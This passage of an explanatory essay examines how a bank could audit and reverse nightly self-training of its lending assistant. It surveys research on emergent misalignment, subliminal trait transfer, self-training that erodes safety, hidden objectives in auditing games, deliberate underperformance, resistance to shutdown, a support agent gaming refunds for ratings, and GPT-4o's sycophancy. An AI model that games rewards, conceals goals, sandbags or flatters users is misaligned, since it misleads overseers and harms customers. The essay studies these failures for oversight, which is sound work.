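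The starting model also affects the outcome. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial world of simple tasks, each with a "good" and a "bad" way of answering. The researchers varied how much of the bad way they included in the models' earliest training, taught all the models the good way, and then gave them eight steps of training on the bad way in one narrow area. For a hard task, the effects of the narrow training spread further in models whose earliest training had included more of the bad way. The ratio of misbehaviour elsewhere to misbehaviour in the trained area rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the ratio hardly changed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some prediction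 is therefore possible, but it relies on access to the model as well as the data. The bank can fingerprint its supplier's model, but its log doesn't record the text the supplier used to train it.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some think it strengthens a misaligned "persona" already present in the model, some think the model infers a bad intent from the data, and some think the training process itself is responsible. A reviewer at the bank would need to know which explanation is right. If the model infers intent, for example, the reviewer should ask what kind of adviser would have written these 412 examples, not just check each one for errors.

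### Subliminal learning

With insecure code, a reader can see that something is wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data with no visible relation to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out the 23% to 38% of outputs that were in the wrong format, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student picked up the teacher's preference.

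In these experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student began as the same model or behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. If the two models share their starting weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data at all, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own training goal. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to the shared weights, and the student now takes a small training step s to bring its output on some text closer to the teacher's. Let J be the table of how strongly each output on that text responds to each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, and training that reduces the squared difference takes the step

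s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

Δ · s = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, the student's J no longer describes how the teacher changed, and the guarantee no longer holds.

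A model that trains on its own output, as SEAL and the bank's assistant do, meets this condition automatically, because teacher and student are neighbouring versions of one model. The bank's use of a small set of added weights may also make transfer more likely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appears when the set of added weights is of certain sizes and vanishes when training adjusts all the weights. The bank could have a different supplier's model write the examples, but traits might still transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes traits passing between small models with different starting weights, and even between models of different sizes.

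If version 184 learns only from version 183, however, subliminal learning can hardly explain a fault that version 183 never had. It better explains why old faults return. If the bank discarded its added weights and trained the supplier's original model on examples that the faulty assistant wrote, the fault might come back even if the bank first deleted everything about interest-only loans from those examples.

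Vo and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. They taught an open model with 7 billion weights to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and deleted any output that contained letters. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left, had that copy write more numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations. The first model named an owl every time they asked it to choose an animal. The next generation did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts. Vo and colleagues ran three such chains and chose two of them because an unusually large share of their output survived the filter, so the figures come from favourable cases. They also tested only one trait, a harmless one, and nobody knows whether a tendency to recommend unsuitable loans would last as long.

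The models had learned from data written under the original model's standard prompt. When the researchers removed this prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although a probe of their internal activity still detected the trait. A bank could miss a fault in the same way if it tested its assistant under different instructions from those it uses with customers.

Some traits can also enter the weights through the prompt. In some of the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher had its trait only because of its prompt. If the bank's prompt for writing nightly examples includes a line about promoting flexible products, the assistant might absorb that preference from examples that never mention it. The log should therefore include both the prompt and the version of the assistant used to write the examples. A reviewer may find these facts more useful than the data themselves.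 They won't always show which trait to test for, though, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can also pass on traits related to the one the teacher had.

### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safety changes when AI systems improve themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. In the experiments closest to the bank's case, they tested models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves. Several of these models had trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents and solves programming problems.

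Every model the researchers trained on its own data became less safe. They ran Absolute-Zero on two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and no single batch caused the decline. The self-written data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a reviewer who searched it for harmful content would have approved it. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own data.

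This is good evidence that harmless-looking self-training can make a model less safe. But each comparison is between a model and an earlier version of itself, so it can't establish that the model became less safe because it wrote the data. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with no safety topics or harmful content, raised the unsafe rate in their tests from 40.75% to 44.85%.

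Shao and colleagues had more success at diagnosis when a system changed its memory but not its weights. They simulated a customer service agent that stored past conversations and the ratings customers gave. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly deteriorated. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Nobody had predicted this, but because the memory was text, the researchers could find the likely cause afterwards by reading it. The bank could confirm such a finding by deleting the entry and repeating the test.

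Readable changes can still have surprising effects. In another experiment, a program optimised the steps that an agent followed when writing code. The new procedure made three attempts and picked the best, which seemed harmless, but the agent's refusal rate on requests for risky code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Although the researchers could see the whole change, they had to investigate to explain its effect. They found that the selection step could favour more detailed answers, which were also more dangerous.

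### Predicting effects from the data

Experiments so far show that what a model learns can surprise people, but they don't measure how often it would surprise someone who had read the training data carefully. Ye and colleagues used AI systems to search for small sets of training examples that looked ordinary but produced one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. They kept 6,575 datasets. One contained everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. Most of the datasets had about 150 examples, the same order of magnitude as a night's data at the bank.

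They then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Excluding four people who failed an attention check left 168 predictions. The researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did cause 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. The researchers named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause 21% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing.

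GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did better, with 86% on the easier measure and 57% on the harder one. But when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 67%, more than the human experts did.

The researchers spent a median of under three minutes on each prediction, and the search had favoured datasets that were hard to read correctly, so ordinary data are probably more predictable. But the test was easier than the bank's task in other ways, because the participants knew that something unusual would happen and had a list of eight possibilities. A reviewer at the bank would have no list, and on most nights there would be nothing unusual to find.

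Other researchers hope to predict an update's effects from how a model processes the data. Before the model trains on the data, Wang and colleagues run it on each example and average its internal activity to get h. They then ask the model a test question and add a multiple of h to its activity a, giving a + αh. The model answers somewhat as it might after training, though its weights haven't changed. The researchers tried this on four datasets that looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found nothing in any of them.

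| Favourite named by the model | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but underestimates a near-total change, and the fourth is badly wrong. The researchers also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a bank that doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which value is best. They knew which preferences to ask about, too. The method estimates how far a suspected behaviour will change, so someone has to suspect it first.

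Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, address that problem for data in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. Their tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They test which of these concepts distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and a person can read the resulting list and decide what the model should not learn. In a widely used open dataset, they found signs that training would weaken a model's defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards), and a model trained on that dataset was easier to jailbreak. The bank's examples have no rejected answers, so the bank would need something else to compare them with, perhaps the examples from earlier nights.

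For the bank, though, predicting effects before training has limited value. Version 184 took only 32 minutes to train, so the bank can train a new version and see how it behaves, as long as it does this before customers use it. The screening methods are more useful for suggesting what to test. If a method like Bhalla's showed that the night's examples mentioned low monthly payments unusually often, the bank could add questions about affordability to its 200 questions about products.

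### Comparing the old and new versions

Another approach, which researchers call model diffing, is to set aside the training data and look for differences between version 183 and version 184. The bank then doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a simple version, in which both models answer the same prompts and another language model reads the answers and suggests how they differ. The results still depend on the choice of prompts, as the drift score does.

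*Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method that depends less on the choice of prompts. The method compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next word and lists the words whose probabilities changed most. Even on unrelated text, these shifts can reveal what a model learned. In the bank's case, the phrase "interest-only" might become slightly more likely in answers about savings accounts before it appeared in any of them.

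Other methods compare models' internal activity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a technique for finding features that fine-tuning changed. The researchers checked these features by strengthening them to see whether the behaviour appeared. They report no false positives, but they tested mainly models that had deliberately been given a narrow new behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily such methods can read a change depends heavily on how the model was trained and how the data was generated, so a technique that works on planted behaviours may do worse on accidental ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that it is still difficult to tell which of a model's features came from the fine-tuning itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that comparing models this way could have caught OpenAI's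 overly flattering GPT-4o update before release, but this is speculation in hindsight.

The best-known test of whether people can find something hidden in a finished model is a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Teams with different access to the model and its training data then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of the four teams found it (*AuditBench*, 2026). In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, questioning the models and reading their answers wasn't enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

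The result of Marks and colleagues is encouraging for anyone who wants outside experts to examine a self-modifying system, but it is weaker evidence about training data, because it doesn't separate what the data contributed from what the teams learned by studying the model. To measure the data's contribution, researchers would need to compare teams with the same access to the model, some with the data and some without it. The teams also examined a finished model, so their success doesn't show that they could have predicted its objective before training. And players in an auditing game know that there is something to find. The bank's staff would have to search version 184 as hard as those teams did with no reason to suspect it, and then do the same for version 185 the next night.

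### Working back from a behaviour to its cause

Knowledge of the data is most useful once someone has noticed a problem. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that part of the model's training had contributed to dishonesty. That part covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and Ye and colleagues cite the business data as an example of ordinary-looking data that had an unexpected effect. Anthropic left that part out when it trained the next model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model is markedly more honest when it works as an agent. The two models differ in other ways, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the business data were to blame. But Anthropic could act on its finding only because it knew what data had gone into the earlier model.

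In principle, an investigator can attribute a behaviour to particular training examples. Attribution methods estimate how much each example pushed the model towards a given answer, so the bank could add a ranking of the 412 examples to its record. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes checking such a ranking by removing the highest-ranked examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the bad behaviour weakens. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that rankings pass this kind of test, since training on high-scoring examples produced more misalignment than training on low-scoring ones. However, the researchers couldn't work out why those examples mattered, the most influential ones differed from model to model, and the scores don't show how examples act in combination. The bank could avoid estimates by retraining with one example removed at a time, which would take about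 nine days on one machine at 32 minutes a run. Even then, it might find that no single example made a difference because dozens had each contributed a little.

Ye and colleagues found that retraining on some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect again. If the bank retrains version 183 once without the suspect examples and the bad advice disappears, those examples may have been the cause, or the advice may have disappeared by chance. The bank should train several times with the examples and several times without them, unless it can reproduce the original run exactly.

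### What the bank can infer from its record

A complete log lets investigators rule out possible causes. A conversation from the morning of 15 October can't have influenced version 184, even if a customer or supplier claims it did. The log also narrows the search to 412 examples and the version that wrote them. If repeated retraining then shows that a group of those examples reliably produces the bad advice, the bank has established a cause, at least for that starting version and those settings. The bank still can't assume that the same examples would have been harmful in June.

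The bank can't infer from harmless-looking data that an update is safe. Shao and colleagues' results are direct evidence against that inference, as is subliminal learning. Even a company that knows its own training data in detail may give this knowledge limited weight. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers whether its models might have pervasive faults that nobody has found. It calls this "somewhat unlikely" based on its training processes, and calls severe faults of this kind "unlikely" based on its assessment of the finished models.

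Recorded test results are stronger evidence of how a system behaves than training data, but they can go out of date even when the system hasn't changed. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose code a language model kept editing to make it more efficient. One edit stored the answer to a permission check to avoid repeating it, which was safe until the researchers changed the rules about who could withdraw permission. A selection program that relied on old test scores then kept choosing unsafe code in 22 of 48 runs, although every affected archive contained a correct version. When the researchers retested the stored versions under the new rules, the program chose a correct one every time on the original set of tests. Likewise, if lending rules change in November, the bank should not rely on October's test results to show that its system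 follows the new rules.

This research also weakens any claim by the bank that it could not have foreseen such trouble. By April 2026, published experiments had shown that harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour on other subjects, and that models can become less safe by training on their own output. The committee therefore had reason to test the assistant on much more than the subjects it was likely to be studying.

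## Whether people can review updates and reverse them in time

Broader tests of version 184 would have helped only if somebody had read the answers, recognised the bad advice and had the power to hold back the release. When a log shows that a person approved an update, readers tend to assume that the person could do all of this. If they couldn't, the approval is a formality, and the bank has to rely on undoing bad updates after release.

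### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe software companies in which AI agents produce changes faster than people can read them. A person still has to approve each change, and does, but has time only to see that the automatic tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a responsibility vacuum. A decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. For a decision D, they define it as

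ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, D happened, and no person or body E had both authority over D and capacity for it. E has authority if the organisation gives E the formal right to make a decision with binding or irreversible effects, whether or not E understands it. E has capacity if E can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it changed and how it could plausibly go wrong. A company can therefore have a vacuum even if it employs people with authority and people with capacity, as long as they are different people. (A committee on which both sit might count as one body with both, if its members talk to each other.)

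A reviewer can understand every decision if the number needing approval each day is no larger than the number a person can properly verify. As the number grows beyond that limit, the reviewer has less time for each one.

Suppose a company's agents produce 200 updates a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. One reviewer working an eight-hour day can review 24 updates, so the agents produce about 8.3 times as many as the reviewer can handle. If the reviewer has to sign all 200, each update gets 2.4 minutes. The company could hire eight more reviewers to keep up, but its agents could double their output the following week at little cost.

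Romanchuk and Bondar think that review fails abruptly rather than gradually. Once the ratio of G to H exceeds a threshold, τ, the reviewer has too little time to understand any single update and approves whatever has passed the tests. They don't estimate τ. They say that it differs between organisations and that their argument only requires it to exist.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue for this without measuring it, and they say that it needs no empirical validation. Part of it doesn't, because with a fixed number of reviewers and no limit on updates, there must be a rate at which the reviewers can't keep up. But the argument can't show whether a particular company has reached that rate. The claim that review collapses also depends on how people behave, and it could be wrong. A sensible reviewer with 200 updates might study 24 carefully and approve the other 176 with little scrutiny, which would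 leave a vacuum for most of the updates but not all. Romanchuk and Bondar's claim that more automatic tests make things worse by tempting reviewers to look only at test results could be wrong for the same reason. Tests could instead handle the routine updates and leave the reviewer with the 24 doubtful ones.

Google DeepMind, at least, doesn't seem to have reached that rate with its code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. People who steer a change while an agent is writing it probably understand it better than people who first see it in a review queue. However, the figure measures involvement, and someone can be involved in a change without understanding it.

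The bank has the opposite problem. It makes one update a night, so G is 1 and a single reviewer has more than enough time. Version 184 still looks like a vacuum, because the people with authority gave permission weeks or months earlier and nobody examined the new version before its release. But if capacity requires being able to read the weights, nobody has ever had the capacity to approve a language model, and the idea of a vacuum doesn't distinguish careful releases from reckless ones. It is more useful to ask whether the reviewer could use tests to find out how the new version behaves in the cases that matter.

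### What reviewers notice

People who have time to test an AI system's work can still miss serious faults in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and faulty in four. In two of the faulty tasks, the code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

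Of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault and usable results, participants failed to fix the fault in 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had made some effort to check it.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
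| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, which makes 28.)

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work might not find this error. Those who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero. The bank's 200 questions about products could miss errors in the same way.

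Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57.1%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51.4% of the hidden faults in the second half, up from 27.8% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant, and their confidence barely changed.

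A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer at the bank who has seen 183 good versions in a row will probably examine the next one less carefully than a reviewer who has just seen a version fail.

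The overall success rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, because participants fixed the hardest fault 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time. Some participants said they would check more carefully if more were at stake, so professional reviewers at a bank might do better. But unlike the participants, the bank's reviewers can't read what they are reviewing.

### What an approval leaves out

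If these participants had been approving releases, many logs would contain the same entry for the person who found the fault and the person who missed it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined 121 documents about four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls that apply to their work, and the terms under which companies supply them. The terms often require users to check the agent's output. Farrag and Saber looked for any record that would show a user had done so, and found none.

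According to GitHub's documentation, its audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but the listed fields don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they examined. Another GitHub control stops automatic workflows from running on an agent's code until a person clicks a button, but the person can click it without reading the code.

A change may be approved without any person reviewing it. Under Cursor's terms, users are responsible for evaluating the suggestions they use, but Cursor also offers a product that evaluates changes itself and approves those below a risk level the user chose in advance. It can run under the user's own account. GitHub's log has a field for whether an AI agent performed an action, but Farrag and Saber found no page that explains whether GitHub would mark these approvals that way. An investigator might therefore mistake an automated approval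 for the user's own.

Farrag and Saber's study covers what companies document about their products, which isn't always what the products do. It is also hard to be sure that a large set of documents omits something. Farrag and Saber originally identified eight things as undocumented, but later readings of the same documents refuted five of those claims. They also point out that even before AI agents, an approval in code review didn't record what the reviewer had understood.

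The bank could keep better records by including the questions a reviewer asked each new version, its answers, and the result that would have led the reviewer to reject it, since the successful participants in Dissanayake's study stood out by what they tested. A critic could then see whether anyone had asked about irregular incomes. Recording only the minutes spent on each review would be less useful, because a reviewer can leave a window open without working.

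### Approving batches or rules

Romanchuk and Bondar think a company has three ways out of the vacuum. It can limit updates to the number people can review, but this gives up much of the benefit of automation. It can let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation, but then no individual has both authorised and understood each update. Or it can make someone responsible for batches of updates, or for the system as a whole. The bank's committee tried something like this in April when it approved a process.

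Batches work well if each update builds on the one before. The day's last version then combines all 200 updates, and the reviewer can spend all 480 minutes testing it instead of 2.4 minutes on each version. If that version has a fault, engineers can search backwards for the update that caused it. But the company must hold back the release until the review is over, or customers will spend the day using unreviewed versions. Batches are much less useful if the 200 updates go to 200 separate programs, because the reviewer then has as much to examine as before.

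A person can instead approve a rule that determines which updates may go out without review, and be accountable for that rule. A company might change its rules four times a year, which leaves plenty of time to consider each change. But the approver needs to know what kinds of update the rule will let through, and can only keep track of this by continuing to check some of those updates.

Random checks catch less than one might expect. Suppose two of the day's 200 updates are harmful and the reviewer examines 24 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the two is

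1 − (176/200 × 175/199) ≈ 0.23

The reviewer also has to recognise a harmful update when it is sampled. If the reviewer does so 39% of the time, as often as Dissanayake's participants fixed a hidden fault, the daily chance of catching one falls to about 9%, and the chance over a five-day week is about 38%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest a company can't rely on sampling alone if a single bad update can do serious harm.

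So the proposal does fill the vacuum in principle, because one person can have both authority over a rule and the capacity to understand it. But for most individual updates, it replaces the reviewer with automatic checks. Romanchuk and Bondar mention high-speed share trading as a precedent, where regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, after failures that happened too fast for anyone to follow. A circuit breaker only has to monitor a price, whereas checks on a self-modifying system have to detect when it has begun to fail at its task.

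### Checks that agents write for themselves

A company might ask the system to write those checks, since it already writes its own updates. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task and improve them over several rounds of testing. They also asked the agents to write checks on the programs' assumptions that would run at every step. They then froze the programs, changed something in the environment, and counted a failure whenever a program's score fell below half its previous level.

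For comparison, the researchers built a general monitor that learned each program's normal range of behavior from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a run fell outside it. The table gives the share of failures that each method missed in programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Task | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 5% |
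| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 18% |
| Running a simulated online service | 64% | 0% |
| Compiling a daily report from several apps | 89% | 61% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0% | 0%, but with alarms on 68% of normal days |

The agents' own checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five tasks, and the monitor caught most of them in three.

One Seaquest program, which used a submarine to rescue divers, checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached one again, so the check never ran and raised no alarm, even though rescues fell to zero. A bank could easily make the same mistake by checking only that every recommendation of a repayment mortgage gave the right monthly cost. That check would raise no alarm if the assistant stopped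 recommending repayment mortgages.

In the three tasks where the general monitor did well, it also raised an alarm for more than half of the programs that still worked after a change, because it reacts to any kind of change. The bank's drift score also reacts to any kind of change, and its false alarms led to the September waiver. A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a program's success fell below half its usual level, missed only 7% to 9% of the failures in those three tasks and caused few false alarms. But this rule works only where the program can observe its own success. The program that compiled daily reports had no way to check whether a report was correct, and the bank may not learn for years that a customer can't afford a loan.

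Cao and colleagues asked Codex to look again at failures that had raised no alarm, without telling it what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all of them in the online service and the daily reports. The main difficulty was noticing the failures. In replays of ten-day Seaquest runs that went wrong, programs achieved 35% of their normal value if nothing called the agent back, 46% if their own checks did, and 81% if the general monitor did. With the programs' own checks, a perfect repairer would have added only about one percentage point to the 46%.

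Better instructions helped the strongest agent, Codex. When the researchers explained that it would be called back only if a check failed, the share of failures that its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the daily reports. Three open models still missed between 84% and 100% of the failures in the daily reports. The experiment also tested programs in a changed environment, not changes to a model's weights, and some of the samples are small (the Kangaroo figure comes from 22 failures). Still, it gives the bank a good reason to have someone other than the assistant choose the checks, and to include a direct measure of whether customers are getting suitable advice.

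### Going back to an earlier version

Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. If the bank could quickly undo any update, weak review before release would matter less. The bank can reload version 183 within minutes, but this may not restore the assistant's earlier behaviour if other things have changed in the meantime.

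Tallam tested this with an AI agent that had a written description of itself and a memory. The original description told the agent to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another language model scored how strongly the agent showed the decisive style in its answers to five difficult workplace questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

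The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the new description, with or without memories. After Tallam restored the original description, it was 5.4. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift survived, although anyone who read the agent's description would have thought that everything was back to normal.

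This is a small experiment, with five tasks, models from one company and a language model as the judge. It concerns memory, and weights might behave differently. Tallam ran a follow-up with ten tasks and models from two companies. It measured how far the answers had moved in wording and meaning, so it needed no judge. The answers again stayed far from the originals after the description was restored. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to being decisive. Tallam acknowledges that almost any extra text might have moved the answers by a similar amount, so the follow-up doesn't establish that memories carried the decisive style forward.

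Tallam did not test restoring the description and clearing the memory together in either experiment. Models like these keep nothing between requests except what the operator sends them, so after both steps the model would receive exactly the same input as at the start, and nothing of the change could remain. The 0.68 therefore measures what happens when an operator reverses only the part that is easy to see.

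So the bank has to save the instructions, any stored notes about customers and the settings along with the added weights, all from the same moment, and restore them together. It also has to keep the conversations of 15 October out of the next night's training, because they contain version 184's advice and version 183 would otherwise write new training examples from them.

Reversal gets harder with time. If the bank goes back one night, it loses only one night of learning, but if it discovers the problem in December and goes back 60 nights, it loses everything useful the assistant has learned since October, perhaps including the details of new products. Staff will be tempted to patch the latest version instead of restoring the old one. Tallam calls this a ratchet and concludes that people should review a system as often as its deepest changing part changes, which for the bank is every night.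 Restoring version 183 also doesn't help customers who have already signed for a loan.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented reversal of a bad update involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff assembled and released each new version, so GPT-4o wasn't updating itself. But users' reactions to its answers helped train it, as they do with Cursor's Composer.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably sycophantic version of ChatGPT's model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, some of them for very personal advice.

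The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

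Before release, the combined model did well in automatic evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some were researching related problems, but none of the release tests measured it. Experienced testers who talked to the model didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

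The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's trials measure quality by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well in such a trial. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on the same kind of user feedback or on a fixed list of tests.

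The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

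That was fast for a service of this size, and OpenAI could do it because it had a good earlier version and hadn't built anything on top of the bad one. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, could release about 24 in the same period. Its engineers would have to work out which versions had the fault before they knew how far back to go, and the one before the latest might be just as bad.

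The case also suggests that a vacuum can arise even when reviewers aren't overloaded. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so its reviewers weren't facing 200 a day. They had time, skill and the power to refuse, but they still didn't understand what the combination of changes had done. Their approval was more than a formality, though, because people at OpenAI weighed a specific warning against specific results and chose to go ahead, and they can answer for that choice.

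OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates, since it had failed to announce this one. It also said it could now block a release if testers judged that the model behaved badly, even when the measurements looked good. A similar rule at the bank would let a mortgage adviser hold back version 184 because its answers seemed odd, without proving that anything was wrong.

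## Whether outsiders can check the record

Almost everything the public knows about how the GPT-4o update went wrong comes from OpenAI. Its account was candid, but nobody outside the company could compare it with the internal records. A regulator would be in the same position if the bank sent over only its log. A forum in Bovens's sense can't do much questioning if it can't check whether the log is true.

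### Unaltered, complete and true of the live system

An outsider who holds the latest fingerprint in a hash chain can confirm that nobody has changed the earlier entries. But an unaltered log may still be incomplete, and it may not describe the system customers are using.

Suppose an engineer at the bank edits the assistant's standing instructions by hand on 14 October to make its answers shorter, using a tool that has no emitter. The log has no entry for the edit, but the chain is unbroken because each fingerprint depends only on what someone entered. The investigators thought the new weights were the most likely cause of the bad advice partly because the log showed no change to the instructions, but that reasoning works only if the log is complete. To test whether it is, an outsider needs records that the bank doesn't write. The cloud company's bills, for instance, should show one training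 run a night, although they wouldn't reveal an edit to the instructions.

Or suppose the bank runs the assistant on three servers, and one of them fails to load version 184. A third of customers keep talking to version 183, although according to the log, version 184 went live for everyone at 02:00. The entry is wrong about which version those customers used, even though nobody has altered it. An outsider could look for the error by asking the same questions of the live service and the bank's stored copy of version 184. This would work only if the two versions gave noticeably different answers and the bank allowed the test.

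### What model providers publish

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether outsiders can make this kind of link between a model's safety evaluation and the model that people use. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards its users, without a matching public disclosure. A company can make such a change by altering the model's weights, its standing instructions, the filter that blocks harmful answers, or the rules that determine which model handles which question.

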